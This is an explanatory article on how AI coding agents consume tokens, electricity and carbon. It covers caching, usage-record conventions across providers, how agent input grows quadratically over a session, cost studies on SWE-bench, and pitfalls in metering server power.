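# Measuring what AI agents cost in tokens, energy and carbon, and why efficiency figures alone mislead

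## What an AI agent consumes, and the units used to count it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step and requests a tool (a file search, a shell command, a web page), the software runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model gives an answer without requesting another tool. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way. Each pass through the loop is a model call, meaning one request to a model in a data centre and its reply. Model calls run on chips that draw electricity, and generating that electricity emits some greenhouse gas on almost every grid.

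Most of the familiar figures for AI's energy use cover one question to a chatbot and its answer, which is much less than an agent's task. Judging an agent means counting what its calls process, working out how much electricity they use and converting that into emissions. Each step has its own unit.

### One request through the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent that uses four model calls to handle a request to fix failing tests. In the first call, the model receives the request and replies with a command to run the tests. The software runs them and returns three failures. In the second, the model replies with a request to read two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it tells the user that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends because this reply contains no tool request. Users can also cap the number of rounds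 or the spending, but neither cap is set by default.

A chatbot asked why the tests fail would make one model call, taking in the question and returning a few paragraphs. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical answer of this kind took about 0.3 watt-hours. The agent made four calls for its small repair. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the software adds each tool result to the existing prompt and sends the whole prompt again. Codex keeps every request self-contained, so each new prompt repeats the old one exactly, followed by the latest reply and tool result. Any follow-up from the user is also added at the end.

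### Tokens, context and the cache

Models process text in tokens, which are chunks of text often shorter than a word. According to Epoch AI, an OpenAI token averages 0.75 words. Each model call takes in input tokens and produces output tokens.

The context is all the text the model receives in a given call: the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far, and every file and test log the agent has fetched. Each model has a maximum context size, called the context window. When a session gets close to that limit, the software usually replaces the older history with a summary.

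Because each prompt repeats the previous one, most of an agent's input has been through the model before. Providers therefore store the intermediate numbers that the model computed for each token and fetch them at the next call, instead of computing them again. A token retrieved like this is a cache read. The rest of the input is fresh and needs full processing. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, studied ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, and their typical call had 804 fresh input tokens, 153,355 cache reads and 389 output tokens. (The billing records split fresh input further, into tokens that the provider stores for next time and tokens that it does not. The chip does the full work on both.)

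The cache works only if the new prompt matches the stored one exactly from the beginning, so changing the list of tools mid-session can force the model to process everything again. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a stored prompt expires after five minutes by default, and each use renews it. If an engineer takes a longer break, the next call in the session might process 150,000 tokens as new.

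### Electricity, and why writing costs more than reading

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a device uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time. One watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour, and 1,000 Wh make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 Wh, or 0.2 kWh, in five hours. Laboratory papers often use joules instead, and one watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

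A chip processes a prompt and generates a reply in two phases, called prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units fully busy for a short time. During decode, it generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, it has to load the model's parameters and the stored context from memory, so it spends most of its time moving data.

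Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, measured the difference in energy use between input and output tokens on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. With efficient serving software, the chip read a prompt of about 112,000 tokens in 3.54 seconds and used 1,005 joules, or 0.28 Wh. At that prompt length, each output token took roughly 750 times as much energy as an input token, so writing a short paragraph of about 150 tokens used as much energy as reading the novel-length prompt.

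Ruf and Detyniecki measured that ratio while running one request at a time. Commercial services handle many requests together and spread the energy used to load the parameters across them, which should lower the ratio. A lower ratio is not in itself a sign of efficiency. With less efficient software, it fell to between 150 and 230 because reading used far more energy.

Sources differ on how much power the chip draws in each phase. Ruf and Detyniecki describe writing as the phase with lower power. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of models on small devices such as a laptop graphics chip, found almost the same average power in both phases, since moving data through memory also uses a lot of electricity. In both accounts, writing uses more energy per token because each token takes so much longer.

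Cache reads fall somewhere in between. They skip the reading phase, but the chip still accesses the stored context every time it writes a token. Vartziotis and colleagues compare this to rereading one's own notes, which takes less effort than a first reading but still takes some. In their typical call, the chip writes 389 tokens and looks up some 154,000 stored positions for each, or about 60 million look-ups in all. How much electricity that takes on a commercial service is still an open question.

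### Carbon, boundaries and what to divide by

Carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, is used to convert electricity use into emissions. It is measured in grams of CO2 equivalent (gCO2e), a unit that expresses other gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. At the US average that Vartziotis and colleagues use, 384 gCO2e per kWh, running the light bulb for five hours emits about 77 gCO2e.

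Making the hardware also causes emissions. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, an industry standard, spreads these embodied emissions over the machine's life. If making a machine emitted 1,000 kg and the machine lasts four years, each hour that someone reserves it adds about 28 grams. The specification multiplies energy by carbon intensity, adds the embodied share, and divides the total by the number of units of work.

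Two choices hide in that formula, and they can change the answer more than any measuring instrument. One is the system boundary, the list of what the measurement includes. Under the SCI specification, energy covers all the hardware reserved for a service, idle machines among it. Vartziotis and colleagues leave idle capacity out of their estimate, along with network traffic, the training of the model and the tools that run on the engineer's own computer. For an agent, the tools are the awkward part, since compiling a large program or running its tests can keep a machine busy for a long time. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, include them by treating each tool call as a fraction or multiple of a model call:

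energy per task = (model calls + tool calls × tool weight) × energy of one model call

They rate the weight only as low, medium or high depending on the tool, so the formula includes a term for the missing electricity but gives no number for it.

The other choice is the functional unit, which is what the cost is divided by. It might be a token, a prompt, a session or a task completed correctly. Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* announced an extension of the SCI standard to AI, which gives tokens as a unit for language models. Tokens suit a company running servers, but someone who wants a bug fixed cares about the cost per bug fixed.

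*Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports three measures for the same agent runs, which differ in the electricity they count and what they divide it by. Energy per token is the electricity used by the model calls divided by the number of output tokens. Model-call energy per completed task divides the same electricity by the number of tasks that passed a check. Energy per completed task also divides by the number of passed tasks, but it adds the electricity used by the tools and by the machine while it waits between calls.

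### Four efficiency figures in common use

An efficiency figure is a ratio, and it is worth asking of each one what goes on top and what goes underneath.

| Figure | What it divides | By what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token | Money charged | Tokens billed, with a rate for each kind | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2: $8 per million fresh input tokens, $0.20 per million cache reads, $40 per million output tokens |
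| Energy per token | Electricity used by model calls | Tokens, either output only or all of them | Ruf and Detyniecki: 0.009 joules per input token |
| Energy per prompt | Electricity used to answer | Prompts sent by users | Epoch AI: about 0.3 Wh |
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | A data centre's total electricity | Electricity that reaches its computing equipment | Vartziotis and colleagues: 1.2, assumed |

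Price per token is the easiest measure to find and the least informative about electricity. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for fresh input on Claude Fable 5.2. That ratio is far from the energy ratio Ruf and Detyniecki measured, although they tested a much smaller model. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to electricity use. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both charge $10 per million input tokens, but a million cache reads cost $1 on Fable 5 and $0.25 on Fable 5.1. Nobody outside the company can tell from this whether a cache read now uses less electricity.

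Energy per token depends heavily on which tokens are counted. For the typical call from the Claude Code records, dividing the electricity by all 154,548 tokens gives a figure almost 400 times smaller than dividing by the 389 output tokens, yet both are called energy per token. Even with a fixed definition, the figure can improve while total energy use rises. Adding a long document to the context raises the energy of the call but lowers the average per token, because each token read takes little energy. For this reason, *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports the energy of a whole request as well as the energy per token.

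Energy per prompt avoids that problem for chatbots, where one prompt means one call, but the prompt is not a stable unit for agents, which can start extra calls. For this reason, *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026), which models the electricity that institutions use through AI tools, drops the fixed value per request and counts agents' extra calls separately, at several context lengths.

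PUE is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so it does not measure the work they do. A data centre that uses 120 units of electricity for every 100 that reach its computers has a PUE of 1.2. If better chips cut the 100 to 80 while cooling and other overheads stay at 20, the total falls from 120 to 100, but PUE worsens to 1.25.

### The chain of factors

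Multiplying four quantities gives the emissions from running an agent:

emissions = tasks × tokens per task × energy per token × carbon intensity

Multiplying the number of tokens by energy per token in kilowatt-hours and carbon intensity in gCO2e per kilowatt-hour gives emissions in grams of CO2e. Embodied emissions are added separately. Energy per token here means electricity for the whole data centre, so a measurement taken at the server must first be multiplied by PUE. It is also an average over fresh input, cache reads and output, and a careful estimate uses a separate rate for each.

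If energy per token halves and nothing else in the chain changes, emissions halve, a real saving that engineers can achieve without asking users to do anything differently. But energy per token is only one of the chain's four factors. Suppose a developer switches from chatting about code to an agent that uses 100 times as many tokens for the job, on a model that needs half the energy per token. If the other factors stay the same, emissions are 50 times higher despite the better efficiency figure. A factor of 100 is not extreme. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents use far more tokens than chat about code, up to 1,000 times as many according to the figure Balani quotes in *Tokens and Greens*.

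### A session of 100 calls

The calculations from here on use one invented coding session of 100 model calls. The first call has a context of 20,000 tokens, which holds the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the user's request. Each later call adds 2,000 tokens, which are the model's previous reply and whatever the tool sent back. The context therefore reaches 40,000 tokens by the eleventh call and 218,000 by the last. If the cache never expires, the last call uses 216,000 cache-read tokens and 2,000 fresh input tokens, plus the output tokens in the reply.

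These are round numbers, but real sessions look similar. Balani cites a benchmark of realistic long tasks in which one scenario averaged about 90 tool calls. In the records of Vartziotis and colleagues, the typical call had about as much context as the invented session reaches at its 68th call. It took in 804 fresh tokens, well under 2,000, but the mean across all calls was about 13,000, probably because some calls loaded large files or refilled an expired cache.

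## Counting an agent's tokens

Every reply from a commercial model includes a short record, usually named `usage`, of the tokens the call processed. Adding up these records over a session, such as the invented one with 100 calls, often gives the wrong total because providers define the fields differently and agent software can omit some calls and repeat others.

### The usage record

Anthropic returns four main token counts with each call. `output_tokens` covers the reply, and the other three cover the input. `cache_read_input_tokens` counts text retrieved from the cache, `cache_creation_input_tokens` counts text the model processed and the provider then stored, and `input_tokens` counts text the model processed but the provider did not store. The name `input_tokens` is easy to misread, because a call's total input is the sum of all three input fields. In Anthropic's example, a 50-token question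 about a stored document of 200,000 tokens has an `input_tokens` count of only 50.

OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input count and reasoning tokens in its output count. In the example in *Observability and usage*, a run has 5,000 input tokens, 1,500 of them cached, and 900 output tokens, 200 of them used for reasoning. The total is 5,900 tokens. Adding all four numbers counts the cached and reasoning tokens twice and gives 7,600, which is 29% too high.

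Google's Gemini mixes the two conventions. NVIDIA's *Vendor Usage Field Reference*, which documents the fields of about twenty services for a benchmarking tool, includes cached tokens in Gemini's prompt count, as in OpenAI's. But reasoning tokens and tool results that go back to the model are not included in the input and output counts, according to LangChain4j's *Class GoogleGenAiTokenUsage*, the documentation for a programming library for building on language models.

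| Provider | Total input | Cache reads | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sum of three fields | Separate field | Inside output |
| OpenAI | `input_tokens` | Inside input | Inside output |
| Google Gemini | Prompt count plus tool results | Inside prompt count | Added on top of output |
| DeepSeek | `prompt_tokens` | Inside input, with a separate count of cache misses | Inside output |

A log that covers several providers needs to convert their token counts to a common format. The safest format uses Anthropic's four types: fresh input stored in the cache, fresh input not stored, cache reads and output. On Claude Fable 5.2, stored fresh input costs $10 per million tokens, a quarter more than unstored. Output costs 200 times as much per token as cache reads, so a single token total gives little idea of the bill.

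### Why input grows with the square of the number of calls

The size of an agent's input follows from the loop itself. Let S be the context at the first call and d the number of tokens that each later call adds. The first call takes in S tokens, the second S + d, the third S + 2d, and call number k takes in S + (k − 1)d. Over n calls, the starting context comes to nS. The additions come to d × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)). Pairing the smallest number in that series with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest and so on gives n/2 pairs that each add up to n − 1, so:

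total input = nS + d × n(n − 1)/2

With S = 20,000, d = 2,000 and n = 100, the first term is 2 million tokens and the second is 9.9 million, so the session's total input is 11.9 million tokens. With 50 calls, it is 3.45 million. Doubling the session from 50 to 100 calls therefore multiplies its input by almost 3.5, and this factor approaches 4 as sessions get longer. With these values of S and d, the two terms are equal at 21 calls, and beyond that most of the input is accumulated history.

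The session also produces 30,000 output tokens, at 300 a call. If the cache never expires, the model processes each piece of text afresh only once, so fresh input equals the last call's context of 218,000 tokens, and the rest of the input is cache reads.

| Token type | Tokens | Share of tokens | Cost on Claude Fable 5.2 | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input, stored | 218,000 | 1.8% | $2.18 | 38% |
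| Cache reads | 11,682,000 | 97.9% | $2.34 | 41% |
| Output | 30,000 | 0.3% | $1.20 | 21% |
| Total | 11,930,000 | 100% | $5.72 | 100% |

Without a cache, the same session would cost about $96. Caching also changes how the computation grows, because fresh input rises linearly with the number of calls and only cache reads rise with the square of that number.

The table also shows why a token total is a poor summary. If the engineer takes a ten-minute break before call 80 and the cache expires, the model has to process 176,000 tokens of old history again. Total input is still 11.9 million tokens, but fresh input rises by 81% and the bill by $1.72.

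The formula shows several ways to reduce input tokens. A 10,000-token test log that enters the context at call 11 adds 890,000 cache reads by the end of the session, but the same log at call 91 adds only 90,000. If the agent requests two tools at a time, it gathers about the same material in 50 calls of 4,000 new tokens each, and total input falls to 5.9 million tokens. If the software condenses the first 50 calls into a 5,000-token summary, the context starts growing again from a smaller size, and total input is about 7.3 million tokens, including the call that writes the summary. However, the condensed history no longer matches the stored prompt, and OpenAI warns that this can prevent reuse from the first changed token onward.

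A run's total input tokens are easy to confuse with the size of its context. In an example from OpenAI, a run makes three calls with 100,000, 150,000 and 80,000 input tokens. OpenAI's software reports 330,000 input tokens for the run, although no call had more than 150,000. The software also keeps the count for each call, which is needed to estimate electricity use because the computation required to generate each token depends on the size of the context at that point.

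### Tokens that logs miss or count twice

Many recent models reason in text before they answer, and providers charge for this reasoning as output. Anthropic's newer models leave the reasoning text out by default. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, users who ask for it get a summary written by a different model, and they pay for the full reasoning in either case. Counting the words in the visible reply therefore underestimates the output tokens. The 300 output tokens per call in the invented session include reasoning.

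Older software can also omit reasoning tokens from its itemized counts. *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a call for which an outdated library showed 1,107 prompt tokens and 1,193 output tokens, but a total of 4,598. The other 2,298 tokens, half of the total, were probably reasoning tokens, which the library had no field for. In another call, the visible output was empty and the gap was 6,109 tokens.

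Agents can also start subagents, which are agents with their own contexts that take on part of a job and report back. Anthropic explains that in its software kit for building agents, the `usage` field on a result covers only the main agent, while a separate field, `modelUsage`, includes the subagents. In August 2026, the kit for the coding tool Cursor also reported only the main conversation, although Cursor billed for subagents too, according to a reply to Aadhithya_Manivannan's post on Cursor's forum, *In SDK , sub agent token calculation*. The full count was available from a separate interface that required a team's access key.

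This gap can make a saving look larger than it is. Suppose the invented session hands 30 of its 100 calls to a subagent that starts with 20,000 tokens and also adds 2,000 at each call. The main agent's 70 calls take in 6.23 million tokens and the subagent's 30 calls take in 1.47 million. The total is 7.7 million, 35% less than without the subagent, because neither agent re-reads the other's history. If the log covers only the main agent, the total appears to be 6.23 million and the saving 48%.

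Failed work also uses tokens, which usage records can miss. After a crash, the final record from Anthropic's kit may show zero in every field, and when a run stops at its spending limit, `usage` omits the reply that exceeded the limit. OpenAI cautions that a missing record does not mean zero usage, and that the cost of a task includes retries.

Other errors make the count too high. When Claude requests several tools at once, the kit writes several messages with the same identifier and usage record, so adding them all counts one call several times. A resumed session's result already includes the earlier tokens, so adding the two results counts those tokens twice. The output count on each message is a placeholder set before the model has written its reply. A careful count therefore includes the input from each call once, uses the output from the final result, and is checked against the provider's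 bill.

### What 16,000 agent runs used

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, published by Longju Bai and colleagues in April 2026, measured these patterns on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that developers reported in public software projects, with tests that check each fix. Bai and colleagues ran the OpenHands agent four times on each problem with each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder. All eight are older than the current flagships, so their shared patterns matter more now than their ranking.

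On average, an agent run used 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn reasoning question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. The abstract gives one rounded figure, 1,000 times. These figures compare different kinds of use. A reasoning question may concern one short function, whereas a SWE-bench problem involves finding and fixing a fault in a whole project. The multiples therefore do not show how many tokens a developer would save by working through the same fault in a chat window.

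Bai and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to input tokens, whose growth they describe as exponential. If each call adds a similar amount of text, input grows quadratically, as in the formula above, which is steep enough to explain very large multiples without exponential growth.

The cost of a task can vary widely from run to run. For each model and problem, Bai and colleagues divided the cost of the most expensive of four runs by the cost of the cheapest. Across the 500 problems, this ratio averages about 2, the figure in the main text, and the 30 reported in the abstract is the extreme. Someone budgeting for many tasks can plan around the average, while someone setting a limit for one task has to allow for the extreme. Runs varied more on problems that needed more tokens on average. There were also large differences between problems. Averaged over all runs, the most expensive problem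 used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest.

When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens, accuracy rose and then fell for the run with the most tokens. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often. This is a correlation, and a lower token limit would not necessarily raise accuracy, because an agent that is already stuck will keep using tokens. But it does mean that a high token count is weak evidence of useful work.

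Token use also differed between models on the same tasks. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models ranked similarly on the 230 problems that all eight solved and on the 100 that none solved, so problem difficulty does not explain the differences between them. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the unsolved problems than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a problem they cannot solve and stop.

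Human estimates of how long a problem will take to fix only weakly predict how many tokens an agent will use on it. Software engineers had sorted the 500 problems by expected fixing time, and the correlation between that order and the token counts was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Almost 7% of the problems expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour, and 11% of the problems in the over-an-hour group used fewer than the average in the under-15-minute group.

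The models did not forecast their own use well either. Bai and colleagues asked each agent to inspect the code, run tests if it wished, and estimate the tokens it would need, without attempting the repair. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Every model underestimated its use, most of all for input tokens. One plausible explanation is that a forecast based on the files an agent expects to read leaves out the re-reading, which makes up most of the total. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 also used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many. The forecasts may still be good enough to flag tasks likely to use many tokens, which could let a provider ask for approval before starting.

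### How the task description changes the cost

Bai and colleagues kept each problem's description the same and changed the model. In August 2026, Smékal did the reverse in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, keeping one model, Kimi K3, and changing the description. He took five problems from SWE-bench Verified and wrote a full specification for each, with sections such as a user story, requirements, edge cases and acceptance scenarios (concrete examples of what must work). He then removed sections one at a time or in groups. He also tested two other prompts: the raw output of the failing tests, and an "oracle" that gave the agent the solution. He ran 12 descriptions of each problem at three levels of reasoning effort and repeated each combination 15 times, for a total of 2,700 runs.

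Cutting the full specification down to a bare user story raised the cost by 29.7% and the number of calls by 16.4%. The cost increase was between 13% and 24% on four problems and 115% on the fifth. Smékal's 90% interval for the average effect runs from 5% to 59%, and the 95% interval just includes zero, so the direction is more certain than the size. The extra tokens did not measurably change the share of problems solved, and they did not come from an agent attempting an easier version of the task.

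Removing the requirements, assumptions, edge cases, list of key entities or success criteria from the specification made no measurable difference, lowering the cost by only a few per cent in each case. Without the acceptance scenarios, however, the agent needed about 7% more calls. At low effort, the raw test output was the least organised prompt but cost the least of the realistic ones on four of the five problems. Concrete detail about which cases fail seems to save an agent some searching, and formal structure adds little.

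The reasoning setting affected cost more than the wording did. The typical run cost $0.12 at low effort and $0.56 at maximum effort. The wording also mattered less as effort rose. The most expensive description cost 2.13 times as much as the cheapest at low effort and 1.61 times as much at maximum effort. A model that reasons at length seems to work out the missing detail itself.

No description made the cost more predictable. When an identical run was repeated, about two-thirds of the repeats fell between the typical cost divided by 1.34 and the typical cost multiplied by 1.34. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most expensive of four such runs would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to the twofold average in Bai and colleagues' data.

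Smékal found a better way to forecast costs than asking the model for an estimate. He ran an unseen problem once, at low effort and with the full specification, for about 11 cents, then used the pattern from the other four problems to predict its cost with every other description and effort level. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without the trial run, and ten trial runs reduced it only to 25%. But the trial run is a complete attempt at the problem and will often solve it, so the method suits a repeated job, such as a nightly check of a codebase, better than a one-off repair.

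Limiting the number of calls in a run can distort counts like these. Smékal first stopped runs at 60 calls, which most often cut off runs with the shortest descriptions because they needed the most calls. He repeated the affected runs with a limit of 120, and 108 of the 112 finished. The original limit would have understated token use in the runs that used the most.

Smékal's results also differ from those of Bai and colleagues on which tokens cost the most. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest cost at every stage with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Smékal's runs with Kimi K3, output made up 2.7% of tokens but 51.1% of the money. Prices differ between the two models, and Smékal's runs were fairly short, with a median of 12 to 38 calls depending on the problem, so less history had accumulated. For an agent like his, trimming the context would save little, and making fewer calls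 would save much more.

### A token is not a fixed unit

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different models can split the same text differently. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in 2026, has a new tokenizer. Anthropic says it can produce between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens as before from the same text, depending on the content. Willison added a model comparison to his token-counting tool and wrote in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026) that, as far as he could tell, Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to change its tokenizer.

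OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* examined the change in real use on its service, which passes users' requests to models from many companies. Opus 4.7 produced 32% to 34% more tokens than Opus 4.6 for prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, and 42% to 45% more for shorter ones. OpenRouter compared each model's count with a count from OpenRouter's own tokenizer instead of running the same texts through both models, so differences in what people sent may account for part of the gap.

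In the invented session, a tokenizer that produces a third more tokens raises both S and d by a third, which raises the total input from 11.9 million to 15.9 million tokens. The files, the test logs and the repair stay the same. If the session's electricity use also stayed the same, energy per token would fall by a quarter, because the same electricity would be divided by a third more tokens.

A model whose tokenizer produces more tokens does not always use more overall, because a better model may need fewer calls or less text. On an internal coding evaluation, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 improved overall token usage at every effort level. Token counts are therefore most useful for comparing runs of the same model. Between models, part of any gap, including the 1.5 million tokens between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, may come from how each one splits text. Bai and colleagues' counts of file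 views and edits do not depend on how a model splits text, and they also show that GPT-5 repeated less work than most of the other models.

The computation behind each token also varies. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* compared how soon answers began with cached and uncached prompts in 2,300 tests. With caching, answers began 7% sooner for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% sooner for prompts of more than 150,000 tokens. These times also include any waiting and network delay, so they do not convert directly into electricity.

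Token labels are partly billing categories. OpenAI notes that its minimum cache lifetime determines which tokens get the lower price but does not guarantee that every request reuses the stored intermediate numbers. A log can therefore list tokens as cache reads even though the chip processed them again.

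## Measuring electricity on hardware you control

Token counts only roughly indicate electricity use, because the energy per token depends on the machine and how busy it is. Someone who runs an open model on their own server can measure the electricity directly. They have to choose which parts of the machine to meter, when to start and stop, how to count the power the machine draws when idle, and how much to add for the building's overhead. Each choice changes the result, some by a factor of two or more.

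### The meters inside a server

The model usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs). A recent NVIDIA GPU keeps a running total of the energy it has used, and most Intel and AMD processors keep a similar total through a feature called RAPL (running average power limit). The energy used by a run is the total at the end minus the total at the start. Many servers also have a small controller on the main board that reports the power drawn by the whole machine.

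In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) read all of these at once on a server with two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and two large Intel processors. An agent using Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, worked through 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, one at a time. The server drew 1,406 watts on average.

| Part of the server | Average power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | 785 W | 55.9% |
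| Two processors | 333 W | 23.7% |
| Memory | 14 W | 1.0% |
| Everything else | 274 W | 19.5% |

"Everything else" is the total minus the metered parts. Luo and colleagues estimate that fans take about half of it and that most of the rest is lost in converting the current. Reading only the GPU counters, as several well-known benchmarks do, would miss 44% of this server's electricity. The share missed ranged from 41% to 45% across the coding tasks, a set of mathematics problems and ordinary chat. Luo and colleagues attribute the size of this share largely to the hardware, since the processors are powerful for a machine with only two GPUs. A correction factor from one server may therefore be wrong for another.

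Processor counters are easy to misread because they overlap. CodeCarbon's *RAPL Metrics*, part of the documentation for a popular measuring tool, explains that the counter for the whole platform already includes the processor, and the counter for the processor already includes its cores. On one laptop, the platform counter showed 9.6 watts, but adding the overlapping counters gave 14.4. On an AMD desktop, two counters each showed 68 watts because both were reading the same meter. Their sum, 137 watts, was more than the whole computer was drawing from the wall.

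The counters also reset to zero when they reach their maximum. On that AMD processor, this would happen about every four minutes at a draw of 280 watts, so software that reads the counter only at the start and end of an hour-long session would miss most of the energy used.

### What CodeCarbon captures and misses

CodeCarbon is a free Python library that reads these counters, adds up the energy and converts it to emissions. According to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the library reads GPU energy from the device and leaves the GPU out if it cannot get a reading. For the processor, it uses the hardware counters if it has permission to read them, and otherwise estimates power from the processor's rated maximum and current load. CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the error of that estimate at roughly −60% to +190% on the machines its developers tested.

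Memory power is almost always an estimate, and a server with 128 GB is assigned the same 38 watts as one with 1 TB. Disks, network traffic and cooling are not modelled. The user can set a PUE to account for cooling and other building overheads, but the default is 1.0, which adds nothing.

CodeCarbon can also limit its processor and memory figures to one program and the programs it starts. The GPU figure always covers the whole device, so on a shared GPU it includes other people's work. When CodeCarbon has to estimate processor power, this setting also changes the formula. At half load, the estimate is 21% of the processor's rated power for the whole machine, but 50% for a single program responsible for all of that load.

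Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared CodeCarbon with a plug-in energy meter costing less than 10 euros. He placed it between the wall socket and a workstation with one GPU, pointed a camera at the meter's display, and ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models. CodeCarbon's estimates followed the general pattern of the meter readings but were always too low, with errors of up to 40%. Multiplying the GPU's rated power by the running time gave estimates that were too high for small models and too low for large ones. This method assumed 300 watts, but the largest measured draw was 534 watts.

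An error that is always in the same direction does less harm when someone compares two similar models on one machine. But Fischer found that the error tends to grow with the size of the model, so CodeCarbon will make a large model look more efficient relative to a small one than it is. A cheap wall meter running alongside the software would show how much electricity CodeCarbon misses.

### When to start, when to stop and what to count as idle

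An agent's software and its model are usually separate programs, so metering only the agent's process can miss most of the energy. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) measured that process's share. On NVIDIA's GB10, which combines a processor and a GPU in one package, the model ran in its own server program, and the agent's process accounted for only 4.7% to 6.1% of the energy. On an Intel machine where the model ran inside the agent's process, the share was more than 80%.

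Metering the agent's own computer captures even less when the model runs at a commercial provider. In one test, an agent using a remote Llama 3.3 70B took 82 seconds on average to answer an arithmetic question. The computer running the agent used about 14 joules, or 0.004 Wh, but this measurement did not include the electricity used by the provider's servers.

Panigrahy and colleagues reserved the GB10 for the experiment, ran one request at a time and counted the whole package's energy, so they didn't have to divide it between programs. They did the same on a Mac, but other programs were using at least 50% of the processor in 399 of 1,046 runs, so they discarded the requests those runs belonged to.

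The measurement starts just before the first model call and stops when the agent returns its final answer, so it includes failed attempts. It excludes setting up the software and cleaning up afterwards (writing logs, shutting down). On the GB10, counting the clean-up would have added 36.4% to the energy of a single model call but only 2.8% to that of an agent, because the clean-up takes about the same energy however long the task was. Counting it would therefore make agents look more efficient relative to single calls than they are. On one type of question, an agent used 38 times as much energy per correct answer as a single call, and counting the clean-up would have cut that to about 14 times.

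The last choice concerns idle power, which the machine draws whether or not it has work. Panigrahy and colleagues measure it separately and subtract it:

energy of the run = energy on the counter − idle power × length of the run

The GB10 package idles at 17.7 watts, and including that idle power raised the measured energy of the same requests by 32%. Subtracting idle power makes sense for a computer that would be on anyway, because the result is the electricity the run added. It makes less sense for a server kept on for the agent, because the electricity it uses while idle is also part of running the agent.

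### The 100-call session on a private server

Running time is a useful check on any of these measurements. Luo and colleagues found that later model calls in a task used more energy because they took longer, while the server's power hardly changed. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) compared single queries with teams of agents on three machines and found that the teams used 6.36 times as much energy and took 6.07 times as long. If a session appears to use twice the energy in the same time, the meter may be wrong.

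The invented session of 100 calls produces 30,000 output tokens. In Luo and colleagues' coding tasks, the server used 58.4 joules per output token, including the energy for reading the context and running the tools. At that rate, the session would use 487 Wh and take about 21 minutes. This is a rough estimate, partly because the server's context limit of 131,000 tokens would force the agent to condense its history after call 56.

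Suppose also that the server draws 500 watts when idle, stays on for an eight-hour day and runs three such sessions in that time. The 1.2 is the PUE that Vartziotis and colleagues assumed.

| What the figure includes | Electricity per session |
|---|---|
| GPUs only | 272 Wh |
| GPUs, processors and memory | 392 Wh |
| Whole server | 487 Wh |
| Whole server, minus idle power during the session | 314 Wh |
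| Whole server, PUE of 1.2 | 584 Wh |
| Whole server, plus a third of the day's idle hours, PUE of 1.2 | 1,980 Wh |

The highest figure is seven times the lowest for the same session and tokens. Most of the difference comes from the seven hours a day when the server is idle, so the owner would save more by switching it off between sessions than by any improvement in energy per token.

### Why a busy server uses less energy per token

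When Luo and colleagues sent the same server 16 chat requests a second, it used 0.92 joules per output token instead of 58.4, a 63-fold reduction. The main reason is batching. The server handles several requests at once, so each time it loads the model's parameters from memory, it uses them for many replies. Raising the rate from one request a second to 16 increased the server's power draw by only 16%, from 1,185 watts, but increased its output from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second. At the higher rate, about 20 replies were in progress at a time.

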